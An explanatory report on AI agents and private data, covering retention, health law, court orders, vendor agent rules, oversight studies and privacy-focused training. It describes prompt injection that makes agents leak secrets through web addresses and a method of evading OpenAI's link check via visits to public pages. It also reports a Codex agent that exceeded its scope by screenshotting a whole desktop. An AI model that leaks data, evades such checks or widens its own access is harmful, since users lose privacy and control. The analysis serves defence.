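The provider may be able to identify the patient without any of these clues, because the patient's account usually includes an email address and perhaps a payment card. Removing names from messages mainly protects against people who see the text but not the account, such as a contractor who reviews samples or someone who obtains leaked logs.

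### What the provider can promise

Once the model provider has the reason for a patient's visit, the patient depends on what the company does with it. The simplest promise the company can make is to delete the data after a set time. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI must keep it for legal or security reasons. Chats that users don't delete can stay much longer. OpenAI normally removes the inputs and outputs of developers who build on its models from its logs after 30 days.

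Some business customers get a stronger promise called zero data retention, under which OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs. The company that makes a booking app can arrange this, but a patient usually can't. The promise covers only OpenAI, not the app or the makers of its tools.

AI companies may also train models on a patient's chats. A model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training text, and deleting a chat doesn't undo training that has already happened. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and it lets consumers choose in their settings. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, it said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days after deletion if not. A patient should turn training off before typing a health question.

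Neither promise necessarily keeps staff from reading a chat. Providers commonly let employees or contractors read some conversations, for example to investigate abuse. A patient who minds this can look for a specific statement of who may read chats and when.

Sealed hardware, usually called confidential computing, relies less on promises. The processor encrypts the data in its memory, and the machine issues a signed statement of which software it is running. The patient's device checks this statement before sending anything, then encrypts the message so that only that machine can open it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works roughly this way, and Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. The design can prevent staff from reading requests and the server from keeping them. The patient still has to trust the chip maker, and researchers with physical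 access have broken some of these protections. Sealed hardware also does not control what happens after the model sends the symptom to another company's tool.

### Whom health law binds

In the United States, a symptom typed into a chat can have very little legal protection, depending on who runs the chat. The privacy rules under HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, bind health insurers, billing clearinghouses, and doctors and hospitals that send claims electronically. They also bind "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for these organisations. If a covered clinic uses an AI agent to sort patients' messages, the company that supplies the agent becomes a business associate. It must sign a contract that limits how it may use the information and requires it to protect the data, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract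 ends, the company must return or destroy the data if feasible.

If the patient types the same symptom into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't apply, because the company works for the patient rather than the clinic. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states have broader laws on health data.

HIPAA also has a "minimum necessary" rule, a legal form of data minimisation. Organisations bound by it must make reasonable efforts to use, request and disclose no more health information than a purpose requires. A clinic's billing agent, for example, shouldn't receive therapy notes. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to the patient or to another doctor for treatment, so it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a specialist the whole record, though the filters described above could be stricter than the law.

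European law covers more companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a European clinic runs the booking agent, the clinic is the controller and the model's provider is normally a processor. A processor may act only on the clinic's documented instructions. It must also secure the data, get permission before bringing in another company, tell the clinic about breaches without undue delay, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the provider decides to train its own model on the records, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds. For health data, those grounds are narrow and include explicit consent.

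When a European patient uses a consumer chatbot directly, the provider is usually the data controller and owes its duties to the patient. The patient can ask the provider to supply a copy of the data or delete it, although the provider may refuse to delete what it needs for a legal claim.

OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced health products in January 2026, with separate versions for patients and healthcare organisations. At launch, OpenAI said it would not train its main models on conversations in ChatGPT Health, and that ordinary chats could not use the files or memories stored there. Anthropic let US subscribers connect their medical records to Claude and said it would not train on that health data. Both companies offered hospitals and clinics services designed for use under HIPAA. Patients' privacy in the consumer versions depends mostly on the companies' own terms, which they can change,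 so patients have reason to read the current terms before connecting a record.

### A court order that overrode deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025, a judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat output that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the order covered even temporary chats and the output of paying developers' apps, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Within days, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

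Suppose a patient discussed panic attacks with ChatGPT and deleted the chat on 1 June 2025. OpenAI's normal policy would have removed it by 1 July. Under the order, OpenAI had to keep it in a separate system, even though the patient had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access it, and only to meet its legal obligations.

The preservation order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored copy of their chats. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, but their exclusion depended on how the court interpreted the order. Zero retention is therefore safer for health data, although a court could still order a company to start keeping records.

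OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports some exceptions, and MLex adds that OpenAI had to keep preserving output from certain accounts. OpenAI also kept the data it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In late October, it still held chats from April to September 2025 and said it would not turn them over to the newspaper "at this time". For a patient in the United States, the chat deleted in June could therefore still exist months later.

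In January 2026, a federal judge in the same case upheld an order for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million of other users' ChatGPT conversations from an earlier period, with identifying details removed. Removing names from that many chats still leaves some rare diseases and unusual family stories, so the patient on trientine might still be recognisable.

### Chats as evidence

A court can also use a chat against the person who wrote it. Bradley Heppner, a business executive under investigation for fraud in the United States, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, kept prosecutors from reading them. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against him in February 2026.

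In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege didn't cover Heppner's exchanges with Claude. First, Claude isn't a lawyer. Second, the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to collect users' inputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Third, Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which told users that it couldn't give any, though Rakoff considered this a closer question. The rule that protects lawyers' preparations for a case didn't apply either, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction.

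Agents found copies of the chats in Heppner's home, so deleting them from Anthropic's systems wouldn't have helped him. But the company's policy still counted against him. Rakoff also cited the January ruling in the OpenAI case, which found that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats that they voluntarily disclose and that the company keeps in the normal course of business. On this reasoning, a provider's retention terms can affect a user's legal rights even if nobody obtains the provider's copy.

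Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out that the court applied ordinary rules to particular facts, and rejects some commentators' reading that any use of AI gives up privilege. Rakoff suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then have counted as the lawyer's agent. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* discusses the ruling alongside *Warner*, in which a federal court in Michigan had, about a week earlier, protected the AI-assisted preparations of a woman who was representing herself.

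US federal courts recognise a privilege for conversations between patients and psychotherapists, similar to the lawyer-client privilege at issue in Heppner's case. Rakoff agreed that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, which would count against a patient who uses a chatbot in place of a therapist. He also held that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by sharing it with Claude. Another court might reason the same way about a patient who pastes a therapist's notes into a consumer chatbot. The patient would have a better argument if the therapist provided the tool under a contract that keeps the notes confidential, because that is closer to the exception Rakoff left open for lawyers.

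## Refusing, asking and telling the user: the rules for OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents

Even with a good vault and filter, an agent has to make some decisions about secrets itself. A patient may paste a password into the chat, or a web form may have a field for a Social Security number that the task doesn't need. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for such cases. OpenAI's rules mostly let an agent act within limits the user has agreed to, while Anthropic bars its browser agent from handling card or ID data at all. Both companies also rely heavily on asking the user, although studies suggest people often miss leaks in what an agent shows them. Agents should therefore ask rarely, and each question should state exactly what data will go to whom.

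### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document is partly a target, and OpenAI's current models don't follow it fully. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually writes it for up to three months ahead.

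The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier covers private data under a wider rule about side effects. These include spending money, sending email, deleting files and making a tool request that contains sensitive user data. Fetching a web page also counts, because the request can carry information out. The agent should keep side effects to a minimum, above all those it can't reverse. Disclosing private data is one of these, because the user can't make the recipient forget it.

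OpenAI also wants the agent to judge the tool and the destination. Using a reputable browser doesn't make a transfer safe if the website receiving the data looks unreliable or asks for information the task doesn't require.

The agent must also work within an agreed scope. This covers which goals it may pursue, what money, data and access it may use, and when it has to stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London. The agent replies with one summary of the flights, the hotel, a $4,000 budget, the travel account it will use and a 24-hour limit, and asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI suggests saving the scope as a structured record that software can enforce. For the clinic booking, the record might contain:

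- allowed tools: the browser and the calendar;
- latest time: 3 pm today;
- maximum cost: $40;
- tool constraints: the browser may open only the clinic's portal;
- additional details: the clinic may learn the reason for the visit, but the calendar may not.

OpenAI's sample record has no separate field for private data, so the most important limit in this case goes in the free text at the bottom, where it would be hardest for software to enforce. The agent must stay within the scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. Any agent it delegates work to must keep to the same limits.

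Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new version changed the rule on side effects from a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers can override, to a "user" rule, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

The change could matter more when a developer writes some of the instructions. In the 2025 text, developers could override user-level rules too. If they still can, a company that builds a booking app on OpenAI's model could relax the rule in instructions the patient never sees. The company probably couldn't tell the agent to publish the patient's diagnosis, because the new text, according to Mowshowitz, puts more emphasis on root rules as protection against exposing private personal information.

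The new version also has a section on memories, past conversations and information from tools, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) calls the most interesting part for teams using these features. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. This would rule out mentioning the patient's panic attacks in an email to their manager. But if the agent uses the note silently, the patient may not know it exists and so won't delete it.

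Users of OpenAI's always-on dots can also set limits with custom rules. A patient might use one to keep health details out of every email. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes these rules and a separate check that runs before a dot acts.

### A Social Security number in a web address

One example in the 2025 Spec concerns a user who wants to know whether they qualify for the earned income tax credit, a US tax benefit for people with low or moderate earnings. The user gives an income of $28,500 and a Social Security number. The agent searches the web and finds a page that recommends an instant check at this address:

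`http://example.com/eitc-check?ssn=YOUR_SSN&income=YOUR_AGI`

The part after the question mark is data for the website. If the agent fills in the user's number and opens the address, the website receives the number before the agent has seen any of the page, with no form to review or button to press first. Websites commonly save the addresses that visitors request, so the number would probably end up in a log. Because the address starts with "http" rather than "https", the connection isn't encrypted, and others on the network could read the number.

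OpenAI prefers that the agent ignore the suggestion, look for more legitimate sources and direct the user to the tax authority's guidance. Text on a web page has no authority under the Spec, even when worded as helpful advice.

The credit requires a valid Social Security number, but the agent doesn't need the digits to judge whether the user qualifies. It needs to know the user's income, marital status and whether they have children. OpenAI's sample answer is that the user likely qualifies, which is too optimistic because an income of $28,500 is above the limit for someone without children. A better agent would have asked about children and not used the Social Security number.

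OpenAI has also built a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which hidden instructions get an agent to load a web address with private data added to the end. The user may never notice, because an embedded image or a link preview can trigger the request in the background. A list of trusted websites wouldn't prevent every such attack, because many trusted sites forward visitors to other addresses.

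OpenAI's software instead compares the full address with an index of public web addresses. A crawler builds this index without access to anyone's conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain this user's secret, and the agent can load it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the software either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. In the tax example, the crawler may have recorded the address with "YOUR_SSN" in it, but not the one with this user's number, so the check would catch the leak even if the page had fooled the model.

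The check only covers secrets in web addresses, so it does nothing about a number that the agent types into a form. It will also raise false alarms, because a link to a private document or a booking confirmation shouldn't be in a public index.

An attacker might also get around the check by encoding the secret in which public pages the agent visits. A Social Security number has nine digits, so an attacker could publish 90 pages, one for each possible digit in each position. If the index had recorded all 90, a hijacked agent could reveal the whole number by visiting the nine that match its digits. OpenAI presents the check as one of several layers of protection and says the company watches for ways around it.

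### Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and type in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use. After the user approves it, Claude asks again only for sensitive steps or changes. In Auto mode, Claude keeps working while a safety check reviews each action and blocks any that look unsafe. If the check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about each step. In Skip mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions.

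Some rules apply whichever mode the user picks. In the clinic example, they work out like this:

| Step | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| Create an account on the portal | Banned |
| Enter the reason for the visit | Needs explicit permission |
| Let the portal connect to another account | Needs explicit permission |
| Enter a card or ID number | Banned |
| Pay the $40 deposit | Banned |

So Claude could fill in most of the booking, but the patient would have to take over at the payment page. The patient could still sign in with 1Password, because Claude would never handle the password.

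The published rules don't entirely agree. According to the permissions guide, Claude never pauses in Skip mode, but entering sensitive information needs permission regardless of the mode. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do at all. A patient who reads both pages can't tell whether Claude would enter "panic attacks" without asking, ask first, or refuse. It is safest to assume that Claude won't ask in Skip mode, and to use Manual mode for anything private.

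Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension for medical information. It recommends a separate browser profile that has no access to healthcare, banking or government accounts. Many people want an agent to handle tasks in those accounts, so they are likely to ignore this advice because following it is inconvenient.

These rules limit what Claude enters much more than what it sees. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. A ban on typing card numbers therefore doesn't stop Anthropic from receiving one that is already on the page. The safety check in Auto mode can create another copy, because it has access to the latest screenshot and Anthropic may keep that screenshot in its record of the check.

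Anthropic's more general rules are in *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It says Claude should handle the information and access people entrust to it as a responsible professional would. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses, but it can't use Claude to illegally violate the privacy of the product's users. For example, a clinic could limit its chatbot to appointments, but it couldn't have the chatbot collect patients' data without authorisation.

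Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, except where mistakes have serious consequences or the lack of a firm rule would encourage manipulation. This exception plausibly covers card numbers on untrusted websites. They also count it as a failure to refuse needlessly or to check in more often than a simple task requires.

### Bans, questions and agreed limits

A flat ban is attractive because the agent doesn't have to judge the situation. Prompt injection often works by making a harmful action look reasonable, and an agent that is never allowed to enter a card number has no reason to consider the attacker's justification. A ban is also easy to test, because every card number the agent enters is a violation.

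But a ban is hardest on the people who need the agent most. Someone who can't use a keyboard because of an injury may want help with the payment page more than with anything else. A ban may also drive users to a less careful agent that accepts the card number. These problems are shrinking for cards, because payment tokens give the agent a safer way to pay, but nothing similar can replace a passport number that a visa form requires.

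The case for asking each time is that the user knows things the agent doesn't. The patient knows whether the receptionist is a neighbour, or whether the clinic already has the diagnosis on file. Asking just before disclosure can also catch mistakes that nobody predicted. The drawback is that questions interrupt the work. A form with 14 private fields would produce 14 questions, and an agent working overnight would stop at the first one and wait until morning.

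If the user and the agent agree on a scope at the start, the user makes one decision while thinking about the task, and the agent can then finish the job. But the user has to predict what will come up. A patient who agrees to share "whatever the clinic's form needs" has also agreed to let the agent answer a question about the family's mental health, perhaps without realising it. Narrower wording avoids this, but the agent then has to ask the user some questions along the way.

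The clinic booking can use all three. The patient approves one list of details for the clinic, the agent never handles the card number, and the agent asks the patient a question only if the form requires something that isn't on the list. The patient would then usually make one or two decisions instead of 14.

An agent that refuses part of a task has to make the refusal visible. If it submits a form without entering the patient's medications, the clinic may conclude that the patient takes no medication, and a doctor might then prescribe tramadol to someone on sertraline. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be open about any part of a task it isn't doing, though it doesn't always have to give its reasons. An agent that won't fill in a field should stop before submitting the form and let the patient complete it.

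### When the secret is already in the chat

Patients will sometimes paste a password into the chat whatever the rules are. The harness sends the password to the model provider before the model can respond, so refusing to use it doesn't undo the exposure. If the agent refuses and stops, the patient has exposed the password without getting an appointment.

The agent can still avoid making more copies. It shouldn't repeat the password in its reply, save it in memory, write it into a file or pass it to another agent, because each of these may have its own log. The harness can also replace the password with a placeholder before it sends the next request. In a 20-step task with the password in the opening message, this would cut the number of requests containing it from 20 to one.

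The most useful advice is to change the password, because copies of the old one will then stop working. The patient should do this on the clinic's website without the agent, sign out other devices, and change the password anywhere else they used it. They can then sign in through a secure form or a password manager, and the agent can continue the booking.

The right remedy depends on the secret:

- **An API key:** the developer should cancel it at the service and create a new one. Deleting the message isn't enough.
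- **A card number:** the bank can replace the card. If only the provider received the number, watching the statements may be a reasonable alternative, but a number that also went to an unknown website calls for a new card.
- **A Social Security number:** people can rarely change it, but in the US they can freeze their credit files, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name.
- **A diagnosis:** nobody can replace it. The patient can delete the chat and any memory the agent saved, though the provider's retention terms decide when the copies disappear.

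The agent also has to be honest about what it can do. A model can't delete the provider's logs, so a reply such as "I've erased your password" would be false, and might persuade the patient not to change it. One short warning is enough, because the patient will learn to skip a warning that appears in every message. A throwaway password on a test website may not need one at all.

It is less clear whether the agent should use the pasted password if the patient insists. The clinic is the proper recipient and the provider already has the password, so typing it into the genuine portal adds fairly little risk if the browser runs on the patient's own computer. But an agent that never types passwords is harder to trick into typing one on a fake page, and using the pasted password would teach the patient that pasting works. The agent should insist on a secure sign-in where one is available; otherwise,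 the patient can sign in by hand in less than a minute.

### Do people notice a leak before they approve it?

Asking the user only protects them if they can recognise a bad disclosure. Zhang, Guo and Li tested this in a 2024 study, first titled *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, by giving 300 people everyday messaging tasks, such as replying to an email. Participants wrote a reply and then compared it with an AI agent's. Many preferred the agent's reply or thought both were good, although the agent's leaked more. As a result, harmful disclosures rose from 15.7% to 55.0%.

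Participants in this survey weren't risking their own secrets, so they may have read less carefully than they would in real life. The survey also used agents from 2024, and some current models leak much less. Still, the result doesn't depend only on the quality of the model. People liked the drafts for other reasons and overlooked the leak, and a newer model that writes better could make leaks easier to overlook. The researchers also sorted participants into six groups with different levels of concern and trust, which suggests that no single setting for how often an agent asks the user would suit everyone.

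Research on attacks suggests the same. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), a team that included the same three researchers tested six agents and 39 people on 234 web pages that contained manipulative content, some of it in fine print that readers skip. The agents were highly vulnerable, but people also fell for many of the attacks, and the team concluded that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent such failures. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but people are presumably no better at noticing such content.

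When people see the same kind of prompt repeatedly and nothing bad follows, they begin to approve it automatically, which psychologists call habituation. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns against a scope so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything, and OpenAI gives the same reason for not limiting agents to a short list of trusted websites.

The design of a warning also matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in ordinary browsers. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's security certificate warnings but only about a third of Firefox's. For Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, the figure was a tenth. So a rare warning with a clear message can work.

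The best data on how users supervise agents come from coding. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they hadn't simply become habituated to approval requests, but seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for code, which the developer can usually restore, but it works badly for a secret, because the website already has it by the time the user steps in.

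Suppose a patient uses an agent to fill in five forms a month, each with 14 fields. If the agent asks about every field and one disclosure that month is a mistake, the patient has to spot one bad question among 70. If the agent summarizes each form instead, the patient has to find the mistake in one of five summaries. The patient could still miss the mistake in a long summary, so the summary should leave out details already approved for that clinic and put anything unusual at the top.

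### What a useful notice contains

A prompt such as "Allow Claude to enter sensitive information?" gives the user almost nothing to decide with. To make a real choice, the patient needs to know what the agent will send, who will receive it, how long they will keep it, and what else the patient could do instead. For the clinic, that could take three sentences:

> Should I enter "panic attacks" as the reason for your visit on the clinic's website? The clinic will probably keep this in your medical record for years. You can also choose "prefer to discuss in person".

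Designers most easily forget to include the alternative. If the only choices offered are to send the information or abandon the booking, most people will send it, even when the clinic would have accepted a blank field. The agent can often tell whether a field can be left blank, because forms usually mark required fields.

How long a recipient keeps the information is the hardest part to get right. An agent may have to search a privacy policy of several thousand words, and the policy may not give a figure. In that case, telling the user "The clinic doesn't say how long it keeps this" is more useful than guessing.

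OpenAI's warning about unverified links shows the address, states that the link may share conversation data with another site, and lets the user copy or open it. The warning would be better if it also highlighted any private data in the address, because few users will notice nine digits in a long link. Most would react to "this link contains your Social Security number".

The harness should supply the facts in a notice wherever it can. A model hijacked by an attacker may describe a transfer to a stranger as a routine step in the booking. The harness has the exact text it is about to send and the destination address, and it can show both to the user. 1Password similarly treats Claude's stated reason for requesting a login as an unverified claim.

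The app has to give a notice about the model provider even earlier, while the patient is still typing, because by the time the model can write "this will be sent to OpenAI", OpenAI already has the secret. For example, the app can detect a card number in the message box and offer the secure form instead. Health questions are harder to detect than card numbers, so it makes more sense for the app to explain retention once, before the first health conversation, than to try to detect every symptom.

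### After an accident

Sometimes an agent captures private data before anyone can decide whether it should. *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a session with the coding agent Codex on 9 June. When a tool for taking screenshots of a single page timed out, Codex took a screenshot of the entire desktop without asking or notifying the user. The screenshot, which included a private browser window unrelated to the work, went into the transcript. The user found it only by scrolling back at the right moment.

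This is one person's account. The user quotes Codex as admitting that it had caused a privacy incident, but that is as weak a piece of evidence as the coding assistant's admission about configuration files. The user also reports having the timestamps and hashes of the captured images, which would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI checked them against its records. Another forum member hadn't seen the problem, but normally let Codex access only the project's own files.

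If the account is accurate, the main fault was in the fallback. The user had let the agent look at one page, and when that failed, the agent gave itself a view of the whole screen, which the agreed scope should have ruled out. Enforcing the limit in the harness is safer, because when a narrow tool fails, the agent then has to stop or ask the user instead of switching to a broader tool.

The user should also have learned of the capture immediately. A notice after an accident, like one given beforehand, should cover what the picture showed and which companies now have it. It should also cover what the software has already done, such as removing the image from later requests, and what the user can still do. If the window had shown a password, the user could then have changed it within minutes. Without a notice, someone who never scrolls back would not know they needed to.

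By the user's account, OpenAI's handling of the complaint made matters worse. The user asked OpenAI to delete the image and confirm that it wouldn't train on it. Support asked for a screenshot of the same private content with only the sensitive part blurred. The user refused and sent the timestamps and hashes, which identify a file without revealing what it shows. Five days after the incident, the user still had no confirmation that OpenAI had deleted the image. A company that offers agents with access to the screen should be able to find and delete an image using only timestamps and hashes.

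### People who never agreed

The private window on that desktop might have shown a message from a friend. Agents often receive secrets about people who aren't their users. Someone who lets an agent read their inbox also gives it messages from hundreds of other people. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asked what would happen to the data of a user's family or employer, and criticised OpenAI for leaving the trade-offs to the user. The family and employer bear part of the risk, but the agent asks only the user for approval.

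Both companies' rules mention people other than the user, though fairly generally. Under the 2025 Spec, the agent should prefer actions that cause them little disruption. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the wellbeing of people it isn't working for. Anthropic's safety advice for its browser extension recommends against using it on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this would exclude email, social media and most office software.

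Lawyers routinely hold other people's secrets, so they have had to find a more precise answer. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a tool that learns from what users enter, because that information might later appear in an answer to someone else.

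A general sentence in the contract between lawyer and client isn't enough for consent. The lawyer has to explain why they want to use the tool, what kind of information they will enter, how others might use it against the client, and how the tool would help with the case. This explanation goes further than the notice in the clinic example because it includes the possible harm. The lawyer doesn't need consent to ask a general question that reveals nothing about the client. The opinion is guidance, and individual US states set the binding rules.

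The opinion works because a lawyer has a limited number of clients and already talks to them. A therapist who wants an agent to summarise session notes, or a manager who wants help with an employee's medical leave, could follow the same approach. The agent could reasonably ask whether the patient or employee has agreed, or offer to work without names.

Applying the same rule to everyone wouldn't make sense. If a clinic's form asks about family history, the patient can't be expected to get a sister's written consent before mentioning her panic disorder. Doctors have always asked patients about their relatives without such consent, so the flow of this information to the clinic is normal under contextual integrity. The agent can still protect the sister by leaving out her name, which it can do without asking anyone. That is about the best it can do for someone it can't reach.

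## Training agents to disclose only what is appropriate

Training is most useful for secrets the model has to read, such as symptoms or a diagnosis, which it can learn to leave out of an email. It is a poor substitute for keeping passwords and keys out of the transcript, because the company that runs the model receives a pasted password before the model does anything. Researchers have trained small models to leak much less often, but in the most thorough of these studies, which used the judgements of 599 people, more than half of the leak-free messages gained through training left out something the task needed.

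### What training can change

Training can still improve the agent's decisions about which files and accounts to open, what to put into tool calls and messages, and what to repeat in its final answer or save in memory. Leaving a file unopened can even protect a secret from the provider. If the booking agent doesn't open the folder of therapy notes, the notes don't enter the transcript.

Training can also protect what the user types if the trained model runs on the user's own computer and decides what to send out. In *Privacy-R1*, Hui, Dong and colleagues train an agent to route pieces of a request between models so that less of the user's private text reaches a remote provider.

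Agents already protect some secrets fairly well. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports tests of 12 agents on 936 office tasks. The average leak rate was 17.1% for card details and 29.4% for Social Security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Card numbers are easy to recognise and sensitive almost everywhere, but whether a clinic booking is private depends on who is asking, so agents have to learn to judge the context.

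### A reward for the right words

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) treated appropriate disclosure as a reasoning problem. Their prompt told the model to decide, before answering, whether sharing each personal detail was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses, software scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. They call their method CI-RL, after contextual integrity.

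*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes a dataset of 729 examples, 590 of them for training. To make them, the team combined a type of task, such as writing an email, with a setting such as healthcare and a principle such as consent. GPT-4 turned each combination into a scenario that listed the information the task requires and the information the agent should withhold. It then filled in names, values and a conversation.

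The reward checks which keywords from the two lists appear in the answer. If A is the set of required keywords and D the set of restricted ones, the score is:

`R = |A present| / |A| − |D present| / |D|`

A response in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose a booking requires four items and two others are restricted. A response with all four required items and neither restricted item scores 1. A response with three required items and one restricted item scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

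The team tested the trained models on PrivacyLens, a benchmark from 2024. It gives a tool-using agent background material, such as old emails, and checks whether the agent's final action reveals anything sensitive. A language model also rates how helpful the action is, from 0 to 3. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results for the original model, the same model with the reasoning prompt, and the model after training:

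| Model | Leak rate: original → prompt → CI-RL | Helpfulness: original → prompt → CI-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% → 28.8% → 31.1% | 1.78 → 1.17 → 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% → 44.8% → 33.7% | 1.99 → 2.13 → 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% → 21.3% → 18.5% | 1.05 → 1.29 → 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% → 42.8% → 33.9% | 2.37 → 2.27 → 2.30 |

Training reduced leaks by a third or more in three of the four models, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The prompt alone reduced Mistral's leaks slightly more than training did, but it made the model much less useful. Llama's leak rate didn't improve, but it was low from the start, possibly because Llama often failed to do the task.

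Reasoning before answering also creates a privacy risk. The model is prompted to discuss every private detail, and the reward depends only on the final answer, so training does not teach it to keep secrets out of its reasoning. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) found that models' reasoning often contains private data, which an attacker can extract through prompt injection and the model can accidentally repeat in its answer.

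Matching keywords is also a crude way to detect a disclosure. If "panic attacks" is on the restricted list, an agent that writes "sudden episodes of overwhelming fear" gets the same score as one that says nothing about them. Likewise, an agent that writes "next Friday" gets no credit if the required keyword is "14 March", even if both mean the same day. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *PrivacyAlign* that 28 of the 729 examples in the CI-RL data had the same value on both the required and restricted lists. In one hotel booking, the reward both encouraged and penalised "250 attendees". About a tenth of the restricted entries had four characters or fewer, such as "john" or "202", which can easily turn up in unrelated text.

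### When a leak pays off

A reward that subtracts one score from another lets the model trade privacy for usefulness. In the booking with four required and two restricted items, an answer with three required items and one restricted item scores 0.25, the same as an answer with one required item and no restricted items. The first answer reveals the patient's private information, while the second probably fails to book anything.

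Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, give credit for helpfulness only if nothing leaks. Their reward uses the share of secrets that leaked, L, and a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, H:

`R = −min(L^α + H^β + b₁, 1)   if L > 0`

`R = b₂ + (1 − b₂) × H^β   if L = 0`

The other letters are settings, with α below 1 and β above 1. With α = 0.5, β = 2, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0.3, a half-helpful response that leaks one of four secrets scores −(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.75. If it leaks nothing, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. A perfectly helpful response that leaks the same secret scores −1, which is lower than the score for the half-helpful response that leaks it, so the model can't make up for a leak by doing the task well.

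PrivAct uses these scores to train the model to prefer better responses over worse ones. With Mistral-7B, the trained system leaked in 11.4% of responses, compared with 23.7% for a rival system that checks privacy in separate steps, and the two were almost equally helpful. A low average is not enough for someone who uses an agent every day and needs it to withhold the secret every time. In another test, the trained system leaked in only 4.2% of responses, but in 27.3% of cases it leaked at least once in ten attempts.

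A strict reward also makes labelling mistakes more damaging. PrivAct takes its lists of secrets from PrivacyLens, which used an early-2024 model to extract them. Tamber and colleagues found a case in which a user asks the agent to email a fertility clinic the details it needs. The list marks her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as secrets. An agent that did exactly what she asked would get a negative score. Errors like this also make PrivacyLens results less reliable, including those for CI-RL.

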